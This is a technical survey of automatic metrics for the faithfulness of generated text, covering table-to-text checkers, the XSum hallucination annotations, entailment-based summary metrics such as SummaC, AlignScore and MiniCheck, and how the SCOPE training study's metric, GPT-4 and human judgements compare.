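The metric did much worse on the human texts, whose wording varies more. A single field, which records whether the place is a restaurant, caused part of the problem. Without that field, the metric found 97.6% of the errors, but its accuracy rose only from 70% to 76.5%. Current language models also vary their wording more than the systems of 2017 did, so the lower row is probably the better guide to how the metric would perform on their output.

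Even LLM judges have trouble finding errors in WebNLG texts generated by recent models. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* compares two judges' labels with manual labels on 110 texts from each of two systems. In the output of T5-Large, an older model fine-tuned for the task, people found 14 unfaithful texts. The better judge, GLM, flagged 11 of them and three faithful texts, for a kappa of 0.75. In the output of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent prompted model, people found nine unfaithful texts and GLM flagged none of them. GLM agreed with the manual labels on 99 of the 110 texts, but kappa was −0.03.

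### Tables that require arithmetic

WebNLG and E2E mostly ask a system to restate its records. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, introduced LogicNLG, a dataset of sentences that follow from a table only after some reasoning. It has 7,392 Wikipedia tables with five sentences each. One of their illustrations uses a medal table like this:

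| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 |

For a table of medals by country, the sentence "Mexico won the most medals" may be faithful while "Canada won more medals than Colombia" is not, because those two countries won four each. Neither sentence can be checked against a single cell, so a checker has to add up each row and compare the totals. Templates would only turn the table into sentences such as "The number of gold medals of Canada is 3", leaving the arithmetic to an entailment model trained on ordinary prose. The omission check is no use here, because any one sentence is meant to leave out most of the table. Word-overlap metrics such as PARENT don't help either, because the words "more" and "fewer" don't appear in the table.

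Researchers have used four automatic scores on LogicNLG. Each is the percentage of a system's sentences that a checker accepts.

SP-Acc, from Chen and colleagues, translates a sentence into a small program and runs it on the table. The parser links words to cells and columns, assembles many candidate programs, and uses a trained model to pick the one that best fits the sentence. The training sentences were all true but came without correct programs, so Chen and colleagues treated a candidate as a good match if it returned "true". But a program can return "true" even when it has little to do with the sentence.

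NLI-Acc, also from Chen and colleagues, converts the table to text and passes it to TableBERT, an entailment model trained on TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables. Chen and colleagues tested both scores on pairs made up of a true sentence and a false version that workers had created by changing a few words. SP-Acc's checker was right 60% of the time and NLI-Acc's 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

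In *PLOG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022) found that SP-Acc's programs were often irrelevant to the sentence and that NLI-Acc accepted too many sentences. They added TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, which also use checkers trained on TabFact but start from models already trained on tables. TAPEX, for example, was pre-trained to predict the results of database queries. On TabFact's test statements, TAPAS is 81.0% accurate and TAPEX 84.2%, compared with 65.1% for TableBERT.

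A study of another generator shows how lenient NLI-Acc can be. Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, reported that NLI-Acc accepted 86% of their system's LogicNLG sentences, while three human raters found 41% of a sample faithful. If the sample was typical, NLI-Acc must have accepted at least about three quarters of the unfaithful sentences. It did better on simpler errors. When Nan and colleagues replaced a name in correct answers to questions about tables, NLI-Acc accepted 36% of the altered answers, compared with 86% of the originals.

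### Four scores for the same GPT-4 sentences

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, applied all four scores to LogicNLG sentences by language models of that year. Human raters also marked each sentence in a sample as supported by the table or not. For GPT-4 with three different prompts, the percentages of accepted sentences were:

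| GPT-4's prompt | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.2 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 90 |
| Two examples | 55.4 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 89 |
| Two examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.2 | 76.8 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 92 |

With no examples in the prompt, SP-Acc rejects more than half of the sentences, while the human raters reject a tenth. SP-Acc and NLI-Acc rank the three prompts in opposite orders. TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc are within about three points of the raters' scores.

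TAPEX-Acc was this close to the human figure only for GPT-4. For the eight other systems that the raters assessed, it was 6 to 27 points lower. In *PLOG*, it was 6 to 22 points higher than the human figure on LogicNLG. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues' raters counted a sentence as correct only if it was also fluent. Their method also raised the TAPEX-Acc of a small model, T5-base, by 9 points, but the raters saw no improvement (40.5% correct before and 40.0% after). So a TAPEX-Acc of 70 does not mean that about 70% of the sentences are faithful.

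Human ratings also vary between studies. Zhao and colleagues' raters accepted 72% of the sentences from R2D2, while Nan and colleagues had reported 41% for the same system. The two studies used different samples and instructions, and perhaps different versions of the system, but the 31-point gap is larger than most of the differences between systems that such studies try to detect.

Zhao and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. They gave the model a table, a sentence and two worked examples, and asked it to reason step by step before accepting or rejecting the sentence. They correlated each metric's scores for the systems with the human scores, leaving out sentences written by GPT-4. The last column below is recalculated from the scores they published for the remaining eight systems.

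| Metric | Accuracy on TabFact | Published correlation | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | 63.5% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| NLI-Acc | 65.1% | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| TAPAS-Acc | 81.0% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| TAPEX-Acc | 84.2% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 78.0% | 0.79 | – |
| GPT-4 as judge | 80.9% | 0.82 | – |

The GPT-4 judge has the highest published correlation, although TAPEX is more accurate on TabFact. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the trained checkers have overfitted to TabFact, where the false statements are rewritten versions of true ones. That is plausible, but the difference between correlations of 0.82 and 0.80 across only eight systems is no evidence for it.

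The published and recalculated figures differ a lot, possibly because Zhao and colleagues calculated theirs on the rated sentences only. The correlations also depend heavily on one weak system, an older GPT-2 model whose sentences the raters accepted only 54% of the time, compared with 71% to 83% for the other seven systems. Without the GPT-2 model, TAPEX-Acc's recalculated correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.07. TAPEX-Acc can distinguish a bad system from a decent one, but these data give little reason to trust its ranking of decent ones.

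### Later tests of table checkers

*FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. It uses Wikipedia tables collected from February to May 2025, too recent for the language models tested to have seen in training. Crowd workers marked errors in statements that four models generated from 50 tables in each of two new sets and 50 older tables from LogicNLG. The correlation with the workers' annotations was 0.12 for TAPAS, 0.11 for TAPEX and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which acted as a judge with nearly the same instructions as the workers.

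TAPEX was also misleading on the study's main question, whether models do worse on new tables. With one of the two prompting methods, its scores fell significantly for three of the four models between the LogicNLG tables and a new set with a broader mix of topics. The workers found no such decline, marking 300 passages as incorrect on the old tables and 269 on the new ones. The new tables may have been harder for TAPEX rather than for the models that wrote the statements, since LogicNLG comes from the same collection as TAPEX's training statements. Onderková and colleagues also noticed that TAPEX did better on simple statements than on complex ones, a serious limitation for a dataset built around reasoning.

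SP-Acc's idea of running a program on the table has held up better than SP-Acc itself. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four open-weight models to write 20 statements about each of 100 small tables, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its statements. For this step it was given the column names but not the cells, so it couldn't hard-code the answer.

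People labelled 2,400 of the statements, and the programs agreed with them on 91.2%. The published percentages imply that the programs rejected 438 of the 477 false statements and 172 of the 1,923 true ones. Balanced accuracy is therefore about 91% and kappa about 0.75. Some programs treated "most" as "all", or rejected an "X or Y" statement because only one half was true.

The quality of the programs depended on the model, with agreement of 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, 96.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's statements were true, so accepting every statement would have given 96.5% agreement. Its programs caught 20 of the 21 false statements and wrongly rejected 14 true ones. These results come from tidy synthetic tables with 15 rows and clearly named columns. A program that works on them could easily fail on a Wikipedia table where one cell reads "1963, 1971, 1973, 1975, 1980"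 and the statement is about the number of wins.

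## Entailment models applied to summaries: the XSum annotations and the metrics that followed

An entailment model can take a news article as input without templates, because the article is already text. But an article may have dozens of sentences, and most entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences. Researchers have tried several solutions and tested many of them on the labels that Maynez and colleagues collected in 2020 for summaries of BBC articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 articles in which the reference summary is the journalist's one-sentence introduction.

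### What the raters marked

Maynez and colleagues collected five summaries of each of 500 XSum articles, four from neural summarisers and one from the BBC journalist. Three raters per summary highlighted the words that the article did not support and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three raters highlighted at least one word in common.

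| Summaries by | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S, the only one pretrained on other text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The journalists' sentences were about as unfaithful as the machines', mostly because an introduction often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The journalists also made a few intrinsic errors, as when one might write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting the two. A summariser trained on such references learns to add information that isn't in the source, as with WikiBio.

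These percentages depend heavily on the rule that a summary counts as unfaithful only if all three raters object, which leaves 23% of the 2,500 summaries as faithful. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, reuse the labels in a benchmark and count only 10.2% as faithful, presumably because they required only two raters to object. The figure would be lower still if one objection were enough, since Maynez and colleagues report marked words in 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries, leaving only about 7% that no rater marked. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large language models, uses half of these labels as a yes/no test and scores it by accuracy, a poor measure when so few of the texts are faithful.

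The raters agreed well by the standards of this field, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 for each set of summaries, compared with 0.30 for the WikiBio workers. However, Maynez and colleagues calculated kappa word by word, and the marked spans averaged six to eight words. Two raters who agree about one span therefore agree about several words at once, which makes this kappa hard to compare with one for whole texts. The raters also marked repetition and incoherence, and neither correlated much with the faithfulness labels (0.06 and 0.07). This suggests that the raters followed the instruction to ignore the quality of the writing, at least for these two faults.

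Which system looks better can depend on whether errors are counted by summary or by word. PtGen had extrinsic errors in slightly fewer summaries than BertS2S (63.3% against 64.1%), but its errors were longer, with 12,075 words summed across the three raters, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

In a second round, raters could use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the summaries marked unfaithful were true. All three raters agreed that between 3% and 11% of each system's unfaithful summaries were true, with the highest share for BertS2S. Later summarisers may add true information more often. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) labelled the names and other entities in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a stronger pretrained model. More than half of the unsupported entities were true, according to Li and colleagues. The first result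 counts summaries and the second counts entities, so a summary with one true addition and one false one is false in the first but contributes one true entity to the second.

### Which automatic scores followed the labels

Maynez and colleagues then correlated several automatic scores with the labels. To measure entailment, they further trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and gave it the whole article at once. BERTScore, like the overlap metrics, compares the summary with the reference text, but it matches words by the similarity of their BERT vectors, so synonyms can get credit.

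| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

ROUGE and BERTScore were unlikely to do well here, because three quarters of the references they compare summaries with are unfaithful. Entailment did better, but it labeled too many summaries as entailed: between 30% and 42% of each system's output, while the raters found between 21% and 27% faithful.

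The entailment score was still useful for choosing between summaries. When Maynez and colleagues used it to pick one of the four machine summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

For the question-answering score, one model wrote questions that the summary answers, and another tried to answer them from the article. If the summary is faithful, the answers from the article should match those in the summary. One summary said that a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine". This garbled sentence passed because the question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from the article was also "coal". The first model wrote only about 1.5 questions per summary, so most of what a summary said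 went unchecked.

### Why a whole article is hard for an entailment model

Laban and colleagues illustrate the problem using a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An entailment model given both full texts assigns a 91% probability that the document entails the summary. When the same model scores the texts sentence by sentence, the last summary sentence gets almost no support.

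One likely reason is the training data. In MNLI, the premise is short and nearly all of it is relevant to the hypothesis, while most of an article is irrelevant to any particular claim. The training data also has no hypotheses that resemble a summary with two supported sentences and an invented one. Length can be a problem too, because many of these models accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest of the article is cut off.

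Laban and colleagues tested how much splitting texts into sentences matters on six datasets of labelled summaries. With a model trained on MNLI, balanced accuracy was 56.4% on whole texts, 57.4% when only the summary was split, 58.7% when only the document was split, and 70.3% when both were. But the gain disappeared when the model was also trained on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with closely similar pieces of evidence, only some of which support them. That model scored 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs, so better training data can provide much of the same benefit as splitting.

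Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had already tried to solve the problem with training data alone. They had no large set of labelled summaries, so they generated errors automatically. Their consistent examples were sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. To make inconsistent versions, a program swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". It also duplicated and deleted random words to prepare the model for clumsy text. FactCC, the BERT model trained on these million examples, takes a whole article and one summary sentence as input. On 503 sentences the researchers had labelled themselves, its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 52% for BERT trained on MNLI.

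FactCC's developers labelled the sentences themselves because crowd workers agreed with each other too rarely. In one experiment the workers' agreement (kappa) was 0.16, and it rose to 0.25 when FactCC's explanations highlighted the relevant passages. Some of that rise may have come from workers following the same highlights.

FactCC did much worse on the XSum labels, with a balanced accuracy of 57.6% in Laban and colleagues' tests. The artificial errors in its training data are mostly contradictions built from the article's own names and numbers, whereas most errors in XSum are additions. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) points out that methods of this kind treat reference summaries as correct. A method that started from XSum's references would label thousands of unfaithful sentences as faithful. FactCC avoids this problem because it starts from sentences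 in the article.

### SummaC: comparing every pair of sentences

SummaC is also the name of two metrics that Laban and colleagues built on sentence pairs. They run an entailment model on every combination of a document sentence D and a summary sentence S. For the example above, it gives these entailment probabilities:

| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D₂ | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
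| D₃ | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| D₄ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS ("zero-shot", because it needs no training of its own) takes the highest value in each column and averages them:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

This is the same formula as RankNLI's. Its balanced accuracy rose from 56.9% with an older entailment model, of the kind earlier studies had used, to 72.1% with the best one.

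When only the highest value counts, one mistake by the entailment model can make an unsupported sentence look supported, and an article of 33 sentences gives the model 33 chances to make one. SummaC-Conv therefore uses every value in the column. It sorts the probabilities into 50 bins of equal width and counts how many fall into each. With only five bins, S₁ would become [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two values are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. A small trained layer gives each bin a weight and turns the counts into one score for the sentence. The summary's score is again the average over its sentences. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

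SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy across the six datasets and SummaC-ZS averaged 72.1%, compared with 62.8% for FactCC. Laban and colleagues chose a separate cut-off score for each dataset, which helps any metric whose scores shift from one kind of text to another.

The results were much weaker on the XSum labels. SummaC-ZS scored 58.4%, barely above the 57.5% for an MNLI model applied to whole texts. A simple program that flags a summary if it names a person, place or organisation missing from the article scored 63.3%. XSum summaries often compress several parts of an article into one sentence, so they are poorly suited to sentence-by-sentence comparison.

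### AlignScore: larger pieces of the source

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each summary sentence with a longer passage. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe the procedure. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the generated text into sentences. A model then estimates the probability A(c, t) that chunk c supports sentence t. The score takes the best chunk for each sentence and averages over the n sentences:

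score = (1/n) Σₜ max_c A(c, t)

Suppose a hospital letter about the pneumonia patient fills three chunks, and a summary has three sentences. The probabilities here are invented.

| | "A 45-year-old man had a persistent cough" | "He had pneumonia and took antibiotics" | "He went home after two days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1: history | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Chunk 2: tests and treatment | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
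| Chunk 3: follow-up | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Highest | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.69. The middle sentence shows the advantage of chunks. If one sentence of the letter gives the diagnosis and another the treatment, neither supports the whole claim alone, but chunk 2 contains both. If they were in different chunks, AlignScore would have the same problem as SummaC.

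AlignScore's model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, but it was unreliable on names and numbers. Given a passage about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, it scored a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.97. A claim that mountains are typically "2,000 ft" high scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Wang and colleagues removed unreliable examples, added ones with altered names and numbers, and trained a new model on about a tenth of the data. Its average area under the ROC curve over four benchmarks was 0.83, against 0.80 for AlignScore.

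### MiniCheck: training examples that need several sentences

*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that earlier checkers fail on claims that contain several facts or rest on several source sentences. According to a summary sentence in one example, some airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable, and experts dispute this. The expert in the source disagrees about labour but agrees about weather, so the sentence is partly unsupported. Existing datasets had few examples of this kind, so the researchers used GPT-4 to produce more.

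The first method starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "the patient took antibiotics", they might be "Everyone on Ward 3 took antibiotics" and "The patient was on Ward 3".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, which makes a supported example.
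4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing. If it judges that the fact no longer follows from what remains, this makes an unsupported example.

The researchers also recombine the facts into shorter claims. A document without the Ward 3 sentence still supports "the patient had pneumonia" but not "the patient had pneumonia and took antibiotics". The model therefore can't learn to accept a claim just because most of it is right.

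The other method starts from a real document, which makes the examples less artificial. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the source sentences one at a time and have a model judge which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. They also check each summary sentence against the other two thirds, which may support it in different words.

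The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters, was trained on these and 21,000 existing entailment examples. The researchers tested it against human labels from ten datasets, using a cut-off of 0.5 for every dataset. Balanced accuracy was 74.7% for MiniCheck, 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 test items cost about 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

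The researchers also trained AlignScore's model further on the 14,000 synthetic examples, and its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. This gain is better evidence that the synthetic data helps than MiniCheck's lead is, because MiniCheck is also the larger model. SummaC-Conv fell to 62.1%, below the 67.9% of the simpler SummaC-ZS. The datasets differ from those Laban and colleagues used, and the fixed cut-off may also have lowered SummaC-Conv's accuracy.

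### QuestEval: asking questions of both texts

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) uses questions instead of entailment, as Maynez and colleagues' weakest score did. A model picks names and nouns from the summary and writes a question that each one answers. Another model answers the questions from the source, and the precision score is the average word overlap between the two sets of answers. One article in the paper describes a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. If a summary places the accident at St James's Palace, the answers to "where" differ. For recall, QuestEval asks questions based on the source, weights them by importance and checks whether the summary answers them. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.42 on the SummEval summaries and 0.29 on a set of 239 XSum summaries.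 Precision alone did better on both, at 0.47 and 0.33, because recall penalises omissions. The overlap is 0 when equivalent answers share no words, as with "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics".

### The metrics on the XSum labels

Wang and colleagues ran most of these metrics on the same data. The table gives each metric's area under the ROC curve on the XSum labels and, separately, its average over the other four summary datasets in their version of Laban and colleagues' benchmark.

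| Metric | XSum labels | Other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of names | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| QuestEval | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| QAFactEval | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues' retrained model | 0.76 | 0.91 |

*QAFactEval* (2021) is another question-based metric. It does worse than matching names on XSum, but very well on the other datasets, which are mainly longer summaries that stay close to the article's wording. The retrained model also gained on the other datasets and lost a little on XSum. A metric's average over a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on one particular kind of summary.

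### One false sentence: minimum or mean

SummaC and AlignScore average over sentences, so they depart from the one-error rule, as RankNLI does. The obvious correction is to use the lowest sentence score instead. The table compares the mean and the lowest score on three summaries. The first is Laban and colleagues' example, and the scores for the other two are invented. The last column gives the geometric mean, which a single very low score reduces more than it reduces the ordinary mean.

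| Summary | Sentence scores | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences, one false | 0.98, 0.99, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Eight sentences, one false | seven of 0.98, one of 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Three sentences, all supported, one heavily paraphrased | 0.98, 0.99, 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

With the mean, the eight-sentence summary scores higher than the faithful one because its seven good sentences outweigh the bad one, so any cut-off that accepts the faithful summary also accepts the longer one. A system can also raise its score by padding a false summary with supported sentences. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that such additions raise scores on most metrics. The minimum ranks all three summaries correctly.

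But taking the lowest sentence score did worse than taking the mean when Laban and colleagues tried both in SummaC-ZS, with balanced accuracy of 68.8% compared with 72.1%. Taking the highest sentence score, which amounts to accepting a summary if any of its sentences has support, got 69.1%.

This is more likely due to noise in the entailment model than to the labels, which mostly follow the strict rule. Suppose the model wrongly gives a very low score to one supported sentence in ten, independently of the others. Using the minimum then rejects 27% of faithful three-sentence summaries and 57% of faithful eight-sentence ones. Using the mean reduces the effect of these mistakes, but also the effect of real errors. As entailment models improve, the minimum should perform better relative to the mean.

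Most XSum summaries are one sentence long, so the mean and the minimum of their sentence scores are the same. But a single sentence can contain several facts and get only one of them wrong. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) observes that human raters lower the score drastically for one such mistake, while automatic metrics mostly reflect the details that are correct, since these are the majority.

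Some later metrics therefore take the minimum score over individual facts. *FIZZ* (2024) splits a summary into facts and compares each with source sentences one at a time. If no single sentence supports a fact, it checks the fact against several sentences together before giving it a low score, which removes some of the false alarms that make the minimum unreliable. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the geometric mean over claims, so a weakly supported claim only lowers the score, but it flags the whole text if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

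Splitting sentences into facts has not helped consistently. *MiniCheck* reports a test in which a claim passed only if every fact in it passed. Average balanced accuracy rose by 1.1 points for AlignScore and 0.3 for GPT-4, but fell by 1.4 for the MiniCheck model, which was already trained to check several facts at once. The claims typically contained two to four facts, so the method required two to four times as many checks.

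## One training method judged by metrics, GPT-4 and people: the SCOPE study

Most people who use faithfulness metrics have no human labels for the texts they want to score. They have trained a new model and want to know whether it is more faithful than the old one, so they score both in several ways and check whether the results agree. Duong and colleagues did this for SCOPE, their training method, using automatic metrics, GPT-4 and human raters. On the main dataset, SCOPE did better by every measure, and GPT-4 and the raters produced nearly the same totals. But the scorers were assessing different things, and the published totals don't show whether they agreed on individual texts.

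### How SCOPE trains a model

SCOPE trains a model to prefer faithful texts to unfaithful ones without anyone having to label errors. It first fine-tunes a pretrained model on half of a dataset of sources and reference texts. For each source in the other half, it then generates a deliberately flawed text token by token. Each token comes from the original pretrained model with probability α and otherwise from the fine-tuned model. Only the fine-tuned model has access to the source, so the pretrained model can only continue the text plausibly.

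In one example, the table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina. With α = 0, the generated text repeats this. With α = 0.4, it describes him as the first woman elected governor in the United States, and with α = 0.9, it is a string of species names.

In the last stage, the model trains on pairs of texts, with the reference text y as the preferred one and the flawed text y⁻ as the rejected one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

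loss = −log σ( β log[p(y|c) / p₀(y|c)] − β log[p(y⁻|c) / p₀(y⁻|c)] )

Here c is the source, p is the model in training, p₀ is a copy of the model from before this stage, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the reference becomes more probable relative to the flawed text. A smaller β lets the model move further from p₀.

If α is too low, the flawed texts are so close to the good ones that training damages the model, which starts to repeat itself. If α is too high, the flawed texts are easy to tell from the good ones and the model learns little. Duong and colleagues used values between 0.4 and 0.6. They compared SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

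### Results on ToTTo

The fullest comparison uses ToTTo, the dataset with highlighted cells, and Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. ToTTo's references are much cleaner than WikiBio's because annotators edited them. For example, one Wikipedia sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title before running at the 1995 World Championships. The table lists only her international competitions, so an annotator deleted the mention of the title. *ToTTo* reports that annotators shortened 85% of the sentences in this way and that raters later found 93.6% of the finished references faithful.

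The two metrics, on a 100-point scale, gave these averages:

| Metric | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| NLI score (Dušek and Kasner's metric) | 46.42 | 51.88 |
| PARENT recall | 80.55 | 86.11 |

The pairwise judgements, as percentages of pairs, were:

| Judge | SCOPE wins | Tie | SCOPE loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 17.7 |
| Human raters | 40.0 | 44.8 | 15.2 |

Duong and colleagues also tested four existing methods for making text more faithful. All four stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning on both metrics, and for three of them GPT-4 rated 91% to 94% of pairs as ties. One of the three, context-aware decoding, reduces the probability of words that a model would also choose without the source. Its inventors suggest a strength of about 0.5, but the best NLI score here came at 0.01, which nearly switches the method off, so many of those ties were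 probably between almost identical sentences.

### The instructions to GPT-4 and the raters

GPT-4 received a prompt containing the data, two texts labelled A and B, and the question of which one "more accurately reflects the information". Under the prompt's definition, a text was faithful if it added nothing and a reader could infer every piece of its information directly from the data. GPT-4 could answer A, B or Tie. The prompt didn't mention omissions or explain what to do if both texts contained errors.

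Duong and colleagues randomly swapped the order of the texts, because LLM judges can favour a text for its position. Over thousands of pairs, this spreads the bias about equally between the two models, so it shouldn't affect which one wins overall, though it may still affect a single judgement.

The human raters were five volunteers, all fluent in English. Each judged a different set of 25 pairs, so each of the 125 pairs apparently had only one rater. The order was again random. They were to consider only faithfulness, and to mark down added information even if it was true. A single unsupported detail made a text unfaithful, and if both texts had errors, the raters had to call a tie.

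The scorers therefore treated the same faults differently:

| Scorer | Unsupported addition | Omission | Errors in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARENT recall | Ignored | Lowers the score | The fuller text scores higher |
| NLI score | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Each text's worst check decides its score |
| GPT-4 | Counts against the text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human raters | Makes the text unfaithful | Unclear | Tie |

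A text that repeated every cell and then invented three more facts would get a perfect PARENT recall score. ToTTo's test set has no public references, so the score can't include recall against a reference. The NLI score does detect additions, but Duong and colleagues report only the combined score, not the separate check for additions.

The raters' instructions are unclear about omissions. Raters were told that a text is faithful if the table supports everything in it, but also that it should not "distort, omit, or add information that is not present in the table". A text can't omit information that isn't in the table, so a rater could reasonably read this as a rule against leaving out information that is. SCOPE's higher PARENT recall suggests that its texts covered more of the table, which may explain some of its 50 human wins.

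### Pairs on which the instructions give different answers

Duong and colleagues print a random selection of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's text. Two of the four ToTTo pairs differ clearly in faithfulness. In one, the data give a candidate's share of the vote as 48.43%. The ordinary model wrote that he won the presidential election, while SCOPE reported only his share. In the other, the ordinary model garbled the roles of three racing drivers.

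Another pair describes the hurler Brian Corcoran. Both texts call him the championship's top scorer with 0-44, but the data as printed don't show that this was the highest tally. The main difference is that SCOPE's text gives the championship's full name. Whether both texts are faithful or both are unfaithful depends on whether the rest of the table supports "top scorer", but the raters' instructions require a tie in either case.

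The remaining pair describes a football match. The data, shortened, are "7 November 2015", "Cardiff City", "2–0", "Reading" and "Cardiff".

| Model | Text | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | "On 7 November, Reading lost 2–0 away to Cardiff City." | (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.93 |
| SCOPE | "Reading lost 2–0 to Cardiff City on 7 November 2015." | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.00 |

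The omission of the year accounts for the whole difference in recall. "Away" doesn't affect recall, though it is the only detail that the data may not support (the data does support it if "Cardiff" is the venue). GPT-4 could have chosen SCOPE's text because of either difference.

In a simpler example from WebNLG, both texts say that the Velvet Underground is associated with the Theatre of Eternal Music, and SCOPE's adds only that the Theatre of Eternal Music is a band. The data support both texts, but GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's. These examples show that GPT-4 sometimes favored the fuller of two faithful texts without being instructed to, but there are too few of them to show how often.

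When both texts have errors, GPT-4 tends to pick the one with the less serious errors. One article from XSum, the dataset of BBC news, reports that a footballer named Fischer is moving from Ajax to Middlesbrough. The ordinary model wrote that Middlesbrough had signed "Nicklas Bendtner", a different player. SCOPE's summary had the right surname but added the first name "Nicky" and an undisclosed fee, neither of which is in the printed article. GPT-4 chose SCOPE's summary, and AlignScore gave it 82.65 out of 100 and the other 0.4. Most readers would make the same choice, but this pair would be a tie under the rule Duong and colleagues set for their raters.

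### The 125 human judgements

The percentages correspond to 50 wins for SCOPE, 56 ties and 19 losses. A sign test, which leaves out the ties, gives a two-sided probability of about 0.0002 for a split at least this uneven if each model had an even chance of winning. SCOPE's lead with these raters is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is uncertain, since SCOPE won 50 of the 69 decided pairs, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 82%. These calculations treat the judgements as independent, but each rater contributed 25 and may have had consistent habits.

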